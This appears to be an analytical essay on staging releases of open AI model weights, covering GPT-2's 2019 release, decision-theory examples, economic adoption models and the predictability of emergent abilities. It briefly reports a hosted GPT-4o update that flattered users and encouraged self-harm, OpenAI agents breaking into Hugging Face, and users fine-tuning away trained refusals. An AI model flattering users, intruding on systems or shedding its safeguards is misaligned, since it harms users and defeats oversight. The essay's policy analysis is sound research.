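# Designing staged releases of AI model weights so that each stage informs the next decision

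## What a staged release of weights is, and what has been tried

A staged release makes an AI model available in steps, or stages. Between stages, the developer studies what the model can do and how people use it, then decides whether to continue, change the plan or stop. This approach matters most when the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the learned numerical parameters that determine its output, because anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model without the developer. For each stage, the developer chooses what to make available, to whom, and how long to wait before the next decision.

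Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though some of these models need specialised hardware to run and others run on a personal device. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists four Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, among the capable open-weight models as of September 2026. It also cites a July estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capability.

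### What a developer can take back

The alternative to publishing weights is hosted access, in which the model stays on its developer's servers and users send it requests. The developer can log or restrict those requests, or cut a user off. Hosted fine-tuning also lets users change a finished model's behaviour by training it further on new data. They choose the data and the training method, while the provider keeps the weights. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July 2026 post from Thinking Machines, the AI company behind the hosted fine-tuning service Tinker, says this arrangement provides most of the benefits of openness. A determined user can do more harm with hosted fine-tuning than with querying alone, but the provider can still monitor use and revoke access.

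Developers sometimes disable or roll back models they host. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for all users after a US export-control order, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of the hosted GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could take down the download page, but existing copies would still work and their owners could keep sharing them.

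Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses both control over the model and the ability to see how people use it. Running downloaded weights on other people's hardware leaves the developer no logs, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes locally hosted models as hard or impossible to monitor. Users can also switch off any filter outside the model and use fine-tuning to remove the refusals trained into it. A developer can therefore act on a problem it discovers before publication, but anything it learns afterward can only inform decisions about other models.

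The hosted stages are only partly reversible. A developer can revoke access, but users keep what they have already produced with the model, and the weights can leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) records that Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion through hosted access in 2022, planning to publish the weights later, and that somebody leaked them 12 days into the release.

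### Staging by size, by access and by audience

Developers have divided releases in three ways, and the choice decides both what they can still withdraw and what their evidence is about.

Staging by size means training a family of models and publishing the smallest first. Each release is irreversible, so the developer keeps control only of the larger models not yet released. The evidence from each release also comes from a weaker model than the next one awaiting a decision, so using it to make that decision requires extrapolation.

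A developer can stage a release by type of access, keeping the model the same but letting users first query it on the developer's servers, then fine-tune it there, and finally download the weights. The evidence from each stage is about the same model being considered for release, and the developer can reverse every step except the last. However, hosted users work under controls that will no longer apply once the weights can be downloaded. Casper and colleagues observe that a developer using a fine-tuning service as a step towards open weights will typically not want to restrict the training data users submit, since the aim is to see realistic misuse.

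Staging by audience means releasing a model to progressively larger groups of users. Cyprus Mail reported that OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, giving access first to a small group of vetted partners and then, in July, to the public, after further testing and meetings with US officials. OpenAI hosted the model throughout. Access is harder to restrict when users download the weights, because any of them can pass the file on. Solaiman calls gating an unreliable technical mechanism for downloadable systems, though still a barrier.

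### GPT-2, February to November 2019

Staged release began with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages by both model size and audience. OpenAI announced the language model, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, on 14 February 2019. It published a much smaller version and withheld the full one because it feared the model could be used for fake news, impersonation, and automated abuse and spam.

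OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the February decision an experiment, set out no further steps and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months, so this was not yet a staged release. OpenAI introduced the term in a May update to the same post, when it revised its stance on withholding, as MIT Technology Review put it, and the February model became the first stage in retrospect.

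| Date in 2019 | Size of the published model | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and sampling code |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text, a simple detector of machine-written text |
| 20 August | 774 million | First version of a report on social impacts, a template agreement for sharing models |
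| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, an updated report, a summary of the model's known biases |

In its earliest posts, OpenAI labeled the three smaller models as having 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. The August date is when OpenAI published its six-month follow-up, *GPT-2* (2019). The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported the final release on the day it happened.

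OpenAI's account of the gaps is in Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. From May the company shared the two larger models with outside researchers, by legal agreement or through a secure interface, and it named four partner institutions:

- Cornell University studied how readily people believe disinformation written by a language model.
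- The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied how extremists could use GPT-2.
- The University of Oregon built tests for bias.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods can still detect the text after fine-tuning.

The template agreement required a partner to report progress every four weeks and to share any manuscript for safety review 30 days before submission. OpenAI meanwhile built detectors and watched public forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. The forum work was passive monitoring, which means watching for misuse that happens unprompted rather than commissioning a test of what misuse is possible. The company also spoke with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

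OpenAI's reasons for proceeding changed from step to step. In May, it judged the 355-million-parameter model riskier than the first but substantially less risky than the largest, and thought many others could already train something similar. In November, it said that readers found the largest model's output only slightly more credible than the 774-million-parameter model's, and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also noted that other developers had released larger models since August, and said it was completing the plan to give the field a test case of a full staged release.

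These reasons differ in kind. The staging produced the reader survey and the forum monitoring. The arrival of comparable models elsewhere would have happened whatever OpenAI did. It is relevant to marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. The wish to complete a test case is not evidence about the model, and would have favoured release on almost any findings.

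### Whether anything could have stopped it

OpenAI's posts and report contain no halt criterion, meaning a result named before a stage begins that would stop the release. The May update listed factors without setting a threshold for any of them: ease of use, the role of humans in producing the text, the likely timing of replication, evidence of use in the wild, demand for beneficial uses, and the views of experts and stakeholders. OpenAI came closest in August, when it said it planned to release the largest model within a few months but that findings from a partner, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could plausibly change this. It did not specify which findings or how much malicious use would change the plan.

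The Middlebury team fine-tuned GPT-2 on four extremist ideologies and showed that the resulting models could generate synthetic propaganda. The August post had mentioned partner findings of this kind, and OpenAI reported this one in the announcement of the final release. OpenAI also read the Cornell surveys in two opposite ways. In August, evidence that people found the text nearly as convincing as real journalism, together with similar results on another model, made OpenAI "generally more cautious" about releasing language models. In November, the small difference between the two largest models made it "more inclined" to release. Both readings are defensible, since the first concerns how persuasive the text is and the second how much the larger model adds, but nobody had said in advance which question would decide the release.

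The forum monitoring also gave only limited support to the finding of "no strong evidence of misuse". Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that it mostly covered people with low or middling skills, and that state-backed groups are notoriously hard to observe. They also wrote that weighing harms and benefits before publication had proved difficult and that there was "an urgent need to develop principled decision-making frameworks".

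None of this makes the decision to publish wrong. But no stage of GPT-2's release led to a halt, so we cannot tell from this case whether the process could have stopped the release.

### Few successors on record

A few developers took similar approaches in 2019. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released their GROVER model incrementally, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. Solaiman found that closed or limited access became more common for language models after that, especially for powerful ones from large companies.

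Developers who publish weights rarely mention staging in their documentation. Casper and colleagues read technical reports for 16 models and found no mention of staged deployment. Ten of these were language models, the most popular from each of the ten organisations whose 2025 models had been downloaded most from the hosting platform Hugging Face as of October 2025. The other six were image and video models that earlier research had linked to deepfakes. By comparison, six of the ten language-model reports mentioned selecting training data with safety in mind.

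This count includes only what developers disclosed, and Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing. For example, their table has a blank under staged deployment for Stable Diffusion, although Stability AI did start with a hosted stage. They also concentrate on technical half-measures, such as splitting a model between the user's device and the developer's server, and exclude ordinary beta testing, so a developer that ran a plain beta may not be counted. Even so, if a developer learned something from a staged release, one would expect to read about it in the technical report.

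### The idea returns in 2026

Thinking Machines published its post shortly after releasing the weights of two language models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The sequence it proposes runs mainly by access and audience. A release begins with hosted querying for a limited population, widens to monitored general availability, and may eventually reach open weights, with hosted fine-tuning as a stage in between. Each form of access has a job:

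- Early querying lets defenders find weaknesses and patch their systems before the public has the model.
- Fine-tuning access lets vetted defenders build tools that detect and block attacks.
- White-box access, which exposes the model's internals, lets vetted safety researchers study how its safeguards fail.
- Monitored public access shows patterns of misuse that could grow once the controls come off.

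This approach improves on GPT-2's staged release because the evidence comes from the model the developer is deciding about, and because defenders also use the waiting time to prepare. Thinking Machines says that the stages do not automatically end in publication, and that at each step a developer should choose the most open option the evidence supports.

Thinking Machines' post leaves open what should justify moving from one stage to the next, how uncertainty should affect the decision, what changes in capability or accessibility should pause progress, and how to measure whether society's defences are ready. The company promises a fuller framework with stop conditions. It justifies its own release of Inkling by citing pre-release tests, including work by four outside organisations with early access, and its conclusion that the model was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight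 models. A developer behind the frontier can rely on that comparison, but Thinking Machines concedes that it gets weaker as the developer catches up. A developer that can't rely on it would need to get the evidence from the stages themselves.

### Four design requirements

For a stage to inform the next decision, its design has to meet four requirements, and each is harder to satisfy than it sounds.

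- The developer sets its criteria in advance. Besides halt criteria these include proceed criteria, the results that permit the next stage. Otherwise a finding such as Cornell's can support either choice after the fact.
- Monitoring can see local use. This applies from the first step of a release staged by size, because even the smallest published model runs on other people's machines. OpenAI could read public forums, but it could not see what people did with GPT-2 at home.
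- Capability steps are small enough for prediction. Each GPT-2 model had roughly two to three times the parameters of the one before. Whether a step that size is safe depends on whether dangerous abilities grow smoothly or appear suddenly in the larger model.
- Pauses are long enough for misuse to appear. The last GPT-2 pause lasted 11 weeks, and Solaiman puts substantial research on social effects at anywhere from several weeks to years. Thinking Machines wants stages to move fast enough for defensive lessons to stay relevant. If open-weight models really do trail by only four to seven months, a developer at the frontier that repeated GPT-2's nine-month schedule could find comparable weights already in circulation before it finished.

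## When evidence is worth the delay

A stage gives the developer evidence but delays the release. During the delay, people who would have used the model go without it, and other developers continue their work. In decision theory, evidence has value only if at least one possible result would lead the developer to choose differently. If the developer would publish the weights regardless of the results, or withhold them regardless, the evidence has no value for that decision.

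The value of a test's result to a developer is called the expected value of sample information. To calculate it, the developer works out the best choice after each possible result, averages the values of those choices, weighted by how likely each result is, and subtracts the value of the best choice available without the test. This value is never negative, because the developer can always ignore the result. The developer then subtracts the cost of running the test and the value lost by waiting for the result.

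### A worked example

All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that publishing a model's weights is worth +10 if the model is safe and −100 if it is dangerous, and that withholding them is worth 0. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance of danger. Publishing at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the default is to withhold. Publishing and withholding are worth the same when the chance of danger is 1 in 11, or about 9.1%.

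Now suppose the developer can run a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and publishes only if the model passes. There is an 81% chance that the model is safe and passes, and a 2% chance that it is dangerous and passes. The plan is worth 0.81 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 6.1. A pass lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 2.4%, well under the break-even point.

By contrast, passive monitoring that catches 10% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones is worth nothing. A quiet stage lowers the chance of danger only to 9.2%, and publishing after it is worth 0.891 × 10 − 0.09 × 100 = −0.09, which is still worse than withholding. The developer therefore withholds whether or not the monitoring flags the model. Monitoring that caught 11% of dangerous models would be worth 0.01, but that gain is too small to justify delaying a release.

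A developer who starts out less worried gets different answers:

| Plan | Value at a 10% chance of danger | Value at a 5% chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |
| Publish now | −1 | 4.5 |
| Publish if the strong test raises no flag | 6.1 | 7.55 |
| Publish if weak monitoring stays quiet | −0.09 | 4.905 |
| Value of the strong test | 6.1 | 3.05 |
| Value of weak monitoring | 0 | 0.405 |

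At 5%, the developer publishes by default, and evidence can stop the release. Even weak monitoring has some value, because a flag would change the developer's decision. The strong test is worth less than before, because the developer would get most of the benefit without it.

If each month of delay lowers the payoff by 0.25, a developer at 5% should be willing to wait about 12 months for the strong test but only about seven weeks for the monitoring. Three months of monitoring would leave the developer worse off than publishing immediately (4.155 against 4.5), while a strong test of the same length would still be worth 6.8.

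Whether a stage is worth running depends on how good the evidence is, how worried the developer already was, and how long the stage takes. Detection rates matter most and are the hardest to know, because the developer has to estimate how much misuse anyone would notice.

### Why irreversibility favours waiting

A developer can publish withheld weights later but can't recall published ones, so keeping the choice open until more is known has value in itself, which economists call option value. The idea goes back to 1974 work by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately by Claude Henry, on irreversible decisions. Someone who compares only "publish now" with "never publish" omits this value and will tend to publish too early.

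Suppose that in the example the chance of danger is 5%, the benefits and harms of access build up evenly over time, and the strong test takes up the first tenth of the period. Publishing at once is worth 4.5, and no later result can improve on that. Withholding the model entirely until the test ends is worth 6.8. Offering hosted access during the test, and withdrawing it if the test flags the model, is worth 7.2, because users get some benefit while the developer can still end access.

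At a 10% chance of danger, the same hosted stage does slightly worse than simply waiting (5.4 against 5.5), because opening access to a model that risky loses value on average. Controls on the hosted model could reverse this if they prevented enough of the harm.

### Economic models of going slowly

Economists have studied the similar problem of how fast a society should adopt a whole technology that may prove harmful and that it may be unable to give up. Their answers depend heavily on where they assume the evidence comes from.

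In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that evidence about a new technology's risk comes with time. In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster. If a disaster happens, the harm is proportional to how capable the new technology has become, and some sectors already using it can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, and this learning happens at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology.

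In this model, adopting early provides no information and may lock a sector into the technology, so adoption should usually start slowly and accelerate. When the potential damage is large, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, because the harm it could do also grows faster. The opposite holds when the potential damage is small. Private firms adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the harm.

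In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. They ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution, since the right parameter values are hugely uncertain and faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

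The example also suggests that a short wait provides little evidence when the passage of time is the only source. Under the example's updating rule, 20 quiet years lower the chance of disaster from 20% to about 8%, but three quiet months lower it only to 19.8%. A three-month stage therefore needs a much faster way of learning than waiting.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that people find out about harm by using the technology. In his two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of noticing this in the first period equals the share of possible adoption that has taken place. Full adoption therefore shows for certain whether the technology is harmful.

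If adoption is reversible, the prospect of learning is a reason to go faster, because the planner can adopt widely and retreat if harm shows up. If adoption is irreversible, the effect depends on what the planner would have done without that prospect. An optimist who would have adopted fully may hold back a little, while a pessimist who would have stayed out may adopt a little to find out more, provided that good news could lead to wider adoption later.

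Gans calls the assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model "lab learning". Under this assumption, the prospect of evidence never speeds up adoption, and it slows adoption only when an optimist faces an irreversible choice. He also notes that laboratory tests can show the direct effects of an AI system but may miss how people change their behaviour in response.

The two papers disagree about going slowly because one assumes that learning happens in the lab and the other that it comes from use, and a release of weights involves both. A commissioned test is lab learning and needs no public release. Publishing weights resembles Gans's experiment, except that the developer can't see what people do on their own machines, so use doesn't give it the evidence he assumes. Publication is also irreversible, so his pessimist would bear the full risk of the experiment and might learn very little. His case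 for speed fits hosted access much better, since the developer can watch that kind of use and end it.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that can raise the level of a technology but never lower it, and that learns both by raising the level and by waiting. Later findings can change what earlier ones meant, for instance when a side effect takes time to appear. The firm may know more than its regulator, and may care too little about harm to others or stand to gain too much if things go well.

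Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, in which the regulator caps the technology's level at each date based on the evidence so far. They prove that this gives the best guaranteed outcome across every way the firm might learn and every such bias it might have. If the number of levels is finite, it is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to drop partway through. The firm may go slower than the cap, which does no harm in their model because the firm holds back to keep the chance of stopping if bad news arrives.

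A staged release is similar in that it sets a cap for now and raises it only if the evidence allows. But the regulator in this model can stop the firm from exceeding the cap. A developer staging its own release has to enforce the cap on itself, which is harder when it stands to gain from moving to the next stage.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also point out that waiting can give others time to reduce the harm. In the example above, if defenders used a stage to cut the damage from a dangerous model from −100 to −50, publishing at a 10% chance of danger would be worth +4 instead of −1. This would be true even if the developer learned nothing about the model during the stage. A developer can therefore justify a pause by what others will do with the time, but it should then check that they are doing it.

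### How much time a developer has

In all three economic models, somebody sets the pace for the technology as a whole. A single developer doesn't set that pace, so part of what it loses by waiting depends on how soon others will publish something comparable.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

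For cyber capability, the July estimate of four to seven months comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), which covers two open-weight models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 roughly matched the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro roughly matched one released five months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, where GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. AISI's measurements through most of 2025 had shown a gap of six to ten months.

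Other estimates are in the same range. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. According to an October 2026 finding listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind on cyber capability. The gap may therefore not be narrowing steadily, and I wouldn't read much into differences of a month or two between indexes.

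Judging by these figures, a developer at the closed frontier that is considering publishing weights can often complete a stage of up to about four months before comparable open weights exist. The figures are less useful for predicting how long an unusually large advance will last. AISI says its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps in cyber capability it saw in April 2026 in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The figures also don't help a developer that is already behind, because its closest competitor may publish next week.

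AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, when those with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before similar capabilities become available without safeguards.

Delay also hurts users, who can't yet run the model privately or adapt it, and who often have to pay more for an alternative. At the prices AISI used, one long run of its network test cost about $85 on the closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. The models performed differently, so these prices aren't for the same result, but the differences are large enough that a developer shouldn't treat delay as harmless to users.

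### When a rival publishes first

A rival's release can make a stage pointless. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of danger, suppose somebody else publishes a comparable model. Most of the benefit and harm is then already available, so the new release adds less of both, say +4 if it is safe and −4 if it is dangerous. Publishing now breaks even at a 50% chance of danger. Failing the strong test would raise the chance of danger to only 47%, so the developer should publish even if the model fails. The test is as accurate as before, but its value falls from 6.1 to zero because the result no longer affects the decision.

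Some evidence supports this argument. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 had built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Another open-weight model with the same ability would add little to what an attacker can already do. Similarly, Hedlin argues that if the United States gave up on open-weight models, Chinese ones would take their place, possibly with weaker safeguards, so American restraint would not remove the risk.

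However, small marginal risks add up over successive releases. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the yearly chance of a serious attack is 1% before any capable model is open, and that each of ten releases raises it by half a percentage point. Every developer can truthfully report that its own model adds very little to the existing risk. Yet after the tenth release the chance is 6%, and nobody decided whether to accept the five-point increase. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one, so the next one looks harmless too.

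I think both arguments are right but answer different questions. If comparable weights are already public and will stay public, a single developer that holds back achieves little, and accumulation doesn't change that. Accumulation does show that comparing each model only with its predecessor is a bad rule for everyone to follow. A developer can correct for some of this by also measuring risk against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available a year earlier, and by counting a rival's model as comparable only after testing it. A rival expected to publish soon hasn't done so yet, and may also be waiting.

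### The argument over open weights in 2026

In a July 2026 letter, a group of companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) counts more than 70 signatories. The companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models help people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

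An incident the same month supports the point about defence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face turned to open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its requests as an attack. In the example, then, delay has a security downside as well as a commercial one. But the incident supports getting capable models to defenders, and a developer could give many of them hosted access with fewer restrictions before publishing any weights.

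Anthropic did not sign. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing that the opposite seemed at least as likely. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes a company statement supporting "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities". The essay calls the statement ambiguous because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Read literally, the statement is a condition for publishing, and it would be usable if it came with a test and a threshold for "dangerous".

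*Open Questions On Open Weights* also argues against putting political effort into a ban now. Governments tend to ignore threats until something goes wrong and then react strongly. Early misuse is likely to be limited, such as costly hacks or a biological attack only a little deadlier than it would have been without AI, so the first incidents would bring restrictions before anything worse happened. The strongest counterargument, in the author's view, is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may attempt an attack in the short interval between slightly helpful models and extremely helpful ones.

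This treats release to the whole world as a stage, with incidents as the evidence. But a ban after the first incident would apply only to new releases. The weights that made the incident possible would still be in circulation, along with anything more capable that developers had published in the meantime. Waiting for incidents makes more sense for harms that society can absorb and learn from than for harms where the first incident could do enormous damage.

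AI companies want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes that companies using the exemption commit in return to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations. The think tank complains that American open releases are voluntary one-offs, which other companies can't plan around. It concedes that the range of models strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish may be narrow.

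Such a schedule would make delay less of a burden for users, who would know roughly when to expect the next model. Letting companies cooperate could also help with accumulation if they agreed on a common baseline. The schedule would work as a staged release only if a model could fail its evaluation and miss its date, and a public commitment to the schedule puts pressure on whoever has to report the failure.

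### Whether good testing makes stages unnecessary

Another objection is that a developer that tests well before release doesn't need stages. A staged release would reveal little more if the tests bring out the model's dangerous abilities, the developer leaves a safety margin for what they miss, and the model is only a small advance on existing ones.

The example partly supports this. A model that passes the strong test has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. Adding the weak monitoring after that is worth about 0.14, which at 0.25 a month justifies a little over two weeks of delay. A second test as strong as the first would be worth about 0.95, or nearly four months, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's, because two tests that miss the same method of misuse are not much better than one.

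The objection is more convincing for hosted models than for published weights, because a developer has no fallback if it misses something before publishing the weights. Tests before publication therefore have to cover what people can do after they remove the safeguards. If the tests cover this, a further stage needs to provide evidence that they could not, such as uses that the testers did not think of.

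## Whether smaller models predict what larger ones can do

A developer that stages a release by size has to extrapolate from weaker models to stronger ones, though less so if it has already trained the stronger ones. OpenAI, for example, had all four sizes of GPT-2 by May 2019 and could test the largest directly, but until it published that model, it could only infer from the smaller ones how the public would use it. A developer that plans its stages before training the later models also has to predict what those models will be able to do.

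An emergent ability is near zero in smaller models and clearly present in larger ones, so it can't be predicted from the smaller models' results. If dangerous abilities are emergent, the harmless release of a smaller model is weak evidence that releasing a larger one will be safe.

### Abilities that appear late

The usual definition of an emergent ability comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which collected dozens of examples from published results. GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction, and scores rose sharply at 13 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

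Developers can also easily mistake a smaller model's failure for a limit of its design, when a larger model would succeed. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, performed at chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers thought the design or the training objective might be responsible and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, roughly three times the size at 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without that change.

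Parameter count is a poor predictor of where such a threshold lies. Chinchilla did well on MMLU with 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, after a similar amount of compute (the number of calculations used in training). A developer that stages releases by size should compare its models by compute or by how well they predict text, because a small model with better training may already be past the threshold.

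### How steady improvement can look sudden

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. An all-or-nothing score gives no credit for an answer that is almost right.

Suppose a task has k steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and an error at one step doesn't make errors at others more or less likely. The chance of getting the first two steps right is p × p, the chance of getting three right is p × p × p, and the chance of completing the task is p to the power k. With illustrative values:

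| Success rate at each step | 8-step task | 32-step task | 128-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 17% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 0.90 | 43% | 3% | almost 0 |
| 0.95 | 66% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.98 | 85% | 52% | 8% |

On the 32-step task, raising the success rate per step from 0.80 to 0.90 barely changes the score, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.98 takes the model from almost always failing to succeeding more than half the time. A test with too few tasks can also miss the ability. At 0.80 per step, a developer that ran 100 such tasks would have only about an 8% chance of seeing at least one success, and would probably record the ability as absent.

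To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues use the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the loss is −log p. They assume that the loss falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

L(N) = (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative.

The chance of getting one token right is then e^(−L), and the chance of getting k tokens right is e^(−kL). Each halving of the loss replaces the success rate with its square root. A model that starts at 0.08% on the 32-step task would go to about 3%, then 17%, then 41%. The loss falls by the same proportion each time, but the score looks flat at first and then jumps.

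In principle, a developer can therefore predict a jump by measuring p, the success rate per step, in several small models, extrapolating it to the larger model, and raising the result to the power k, the number of steps. However, small errors in p compound over the steps. If the developer forecasts a p of 0.95 and the true value is 0.97, it will expect a success rate of 19% on the 32-step task and get 38%.

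Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers rose abruptly with size, but when they rescored the same answers by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement was smooth. With a larger set of questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on the original all-or-nothing measure. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests, appeared under two measures, both all-or-nothing.

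Wei and colleagues found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved in small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they said this improvement did not predict the model size at which the scores would start to rise.

### Where the formula goes wrong

Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, but that they use it because the results resemble the published jumps. The assumption can mislead a developer in either direction, as two illustrative cases show.

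Suppose a task has 32 steps that must all succeed. A small model has a success rate of 0.98 on 31 of them and 0.02 on the other. Raising the average rate, 0.95, to the 32nd power predicts that the model will complete the task 19% of the time, but the true figure is about 1%. If a larger model raises the rate on the hard step to 0.90, it will complete the task 48% of the time, even though the average per step has only risen to about 0.98. A developer would have to measure each step separately, rather than track the average, to know that a single step was holding the smaller model back.

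Errors can also be concentrated in certain tasks. A model that gets every step right on 90% of tasks and every step wrong on the rest has an average per-step accuracy of 0.90. The formula predicts that it will complete 3% of tasks, but it completes 90%. A model that corrects its own mistakes will also do better than the formula predicts.

Some jumps remain even with smoother measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and a second exam, C-Eval, during training. The same tipping points appeared in accuracy, the probability assigned to the right answer, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that requires a minimum number of layers at each level of difficulty,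 so p itself can jump.

The choice of measure explains many published jumps in capability, but a developer can't assume it explains the jump it is worried about. Using a smoother measure also doesn't make the harm increase more gradually. If an attack works only when every step succeeds, the all-or-nothing score is what matters to the victim, and partial scores are useful because they give earlier warning.

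### How far ahead forecasts reach

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, made forecasts using data on models from many developers. They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families and found that three underlying numbers accounted for about 97% of the variation in those scores. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating those three numbers to performance on a harder task.

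In their main test, they fitted the curve on 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then predicted the results of 30 stronger models. They included four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. For the two arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter of that level because too many of the weaker models already had near-perfect scores. The forecasts were accurate on all four tasks, with much lower mean squared error than forecasts based on training compute alone. They also registered their predictions in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The predictions again held up.

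That is a long way to extrapolate, but the method needs the larger model's own scores on standard benchmarks. The method can save the developer from running a difficult or hazardous test on a model it has already trained. To forecast a model it hasn't trained, the developer would also have to predict those benchmark scores, which adds another source of error. Ruan and colleagues could often forecast the jump from models that scored only slightly above chance, but if every available model scores at chance, there is almost nothing to fit a curve to.

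Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, take on that harder case. They found that fine-tuning on examples of a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples move the threshold further down. Their method has four steps:

1. Take several small models, or several saved versions of one model from different points in its training, that all score at chance.
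2. Fine-tune each on different numbers of examples and record the loss at which scores begin to rise.
3. Fit a curve for how that threshold moves with the number of examples. Theirs has the form E(D) = a(log D)^b + C, where E is the loss at the threshold, D is the number of examples, and a, b and C come from the data.
4. Extend the curve back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which a model should acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

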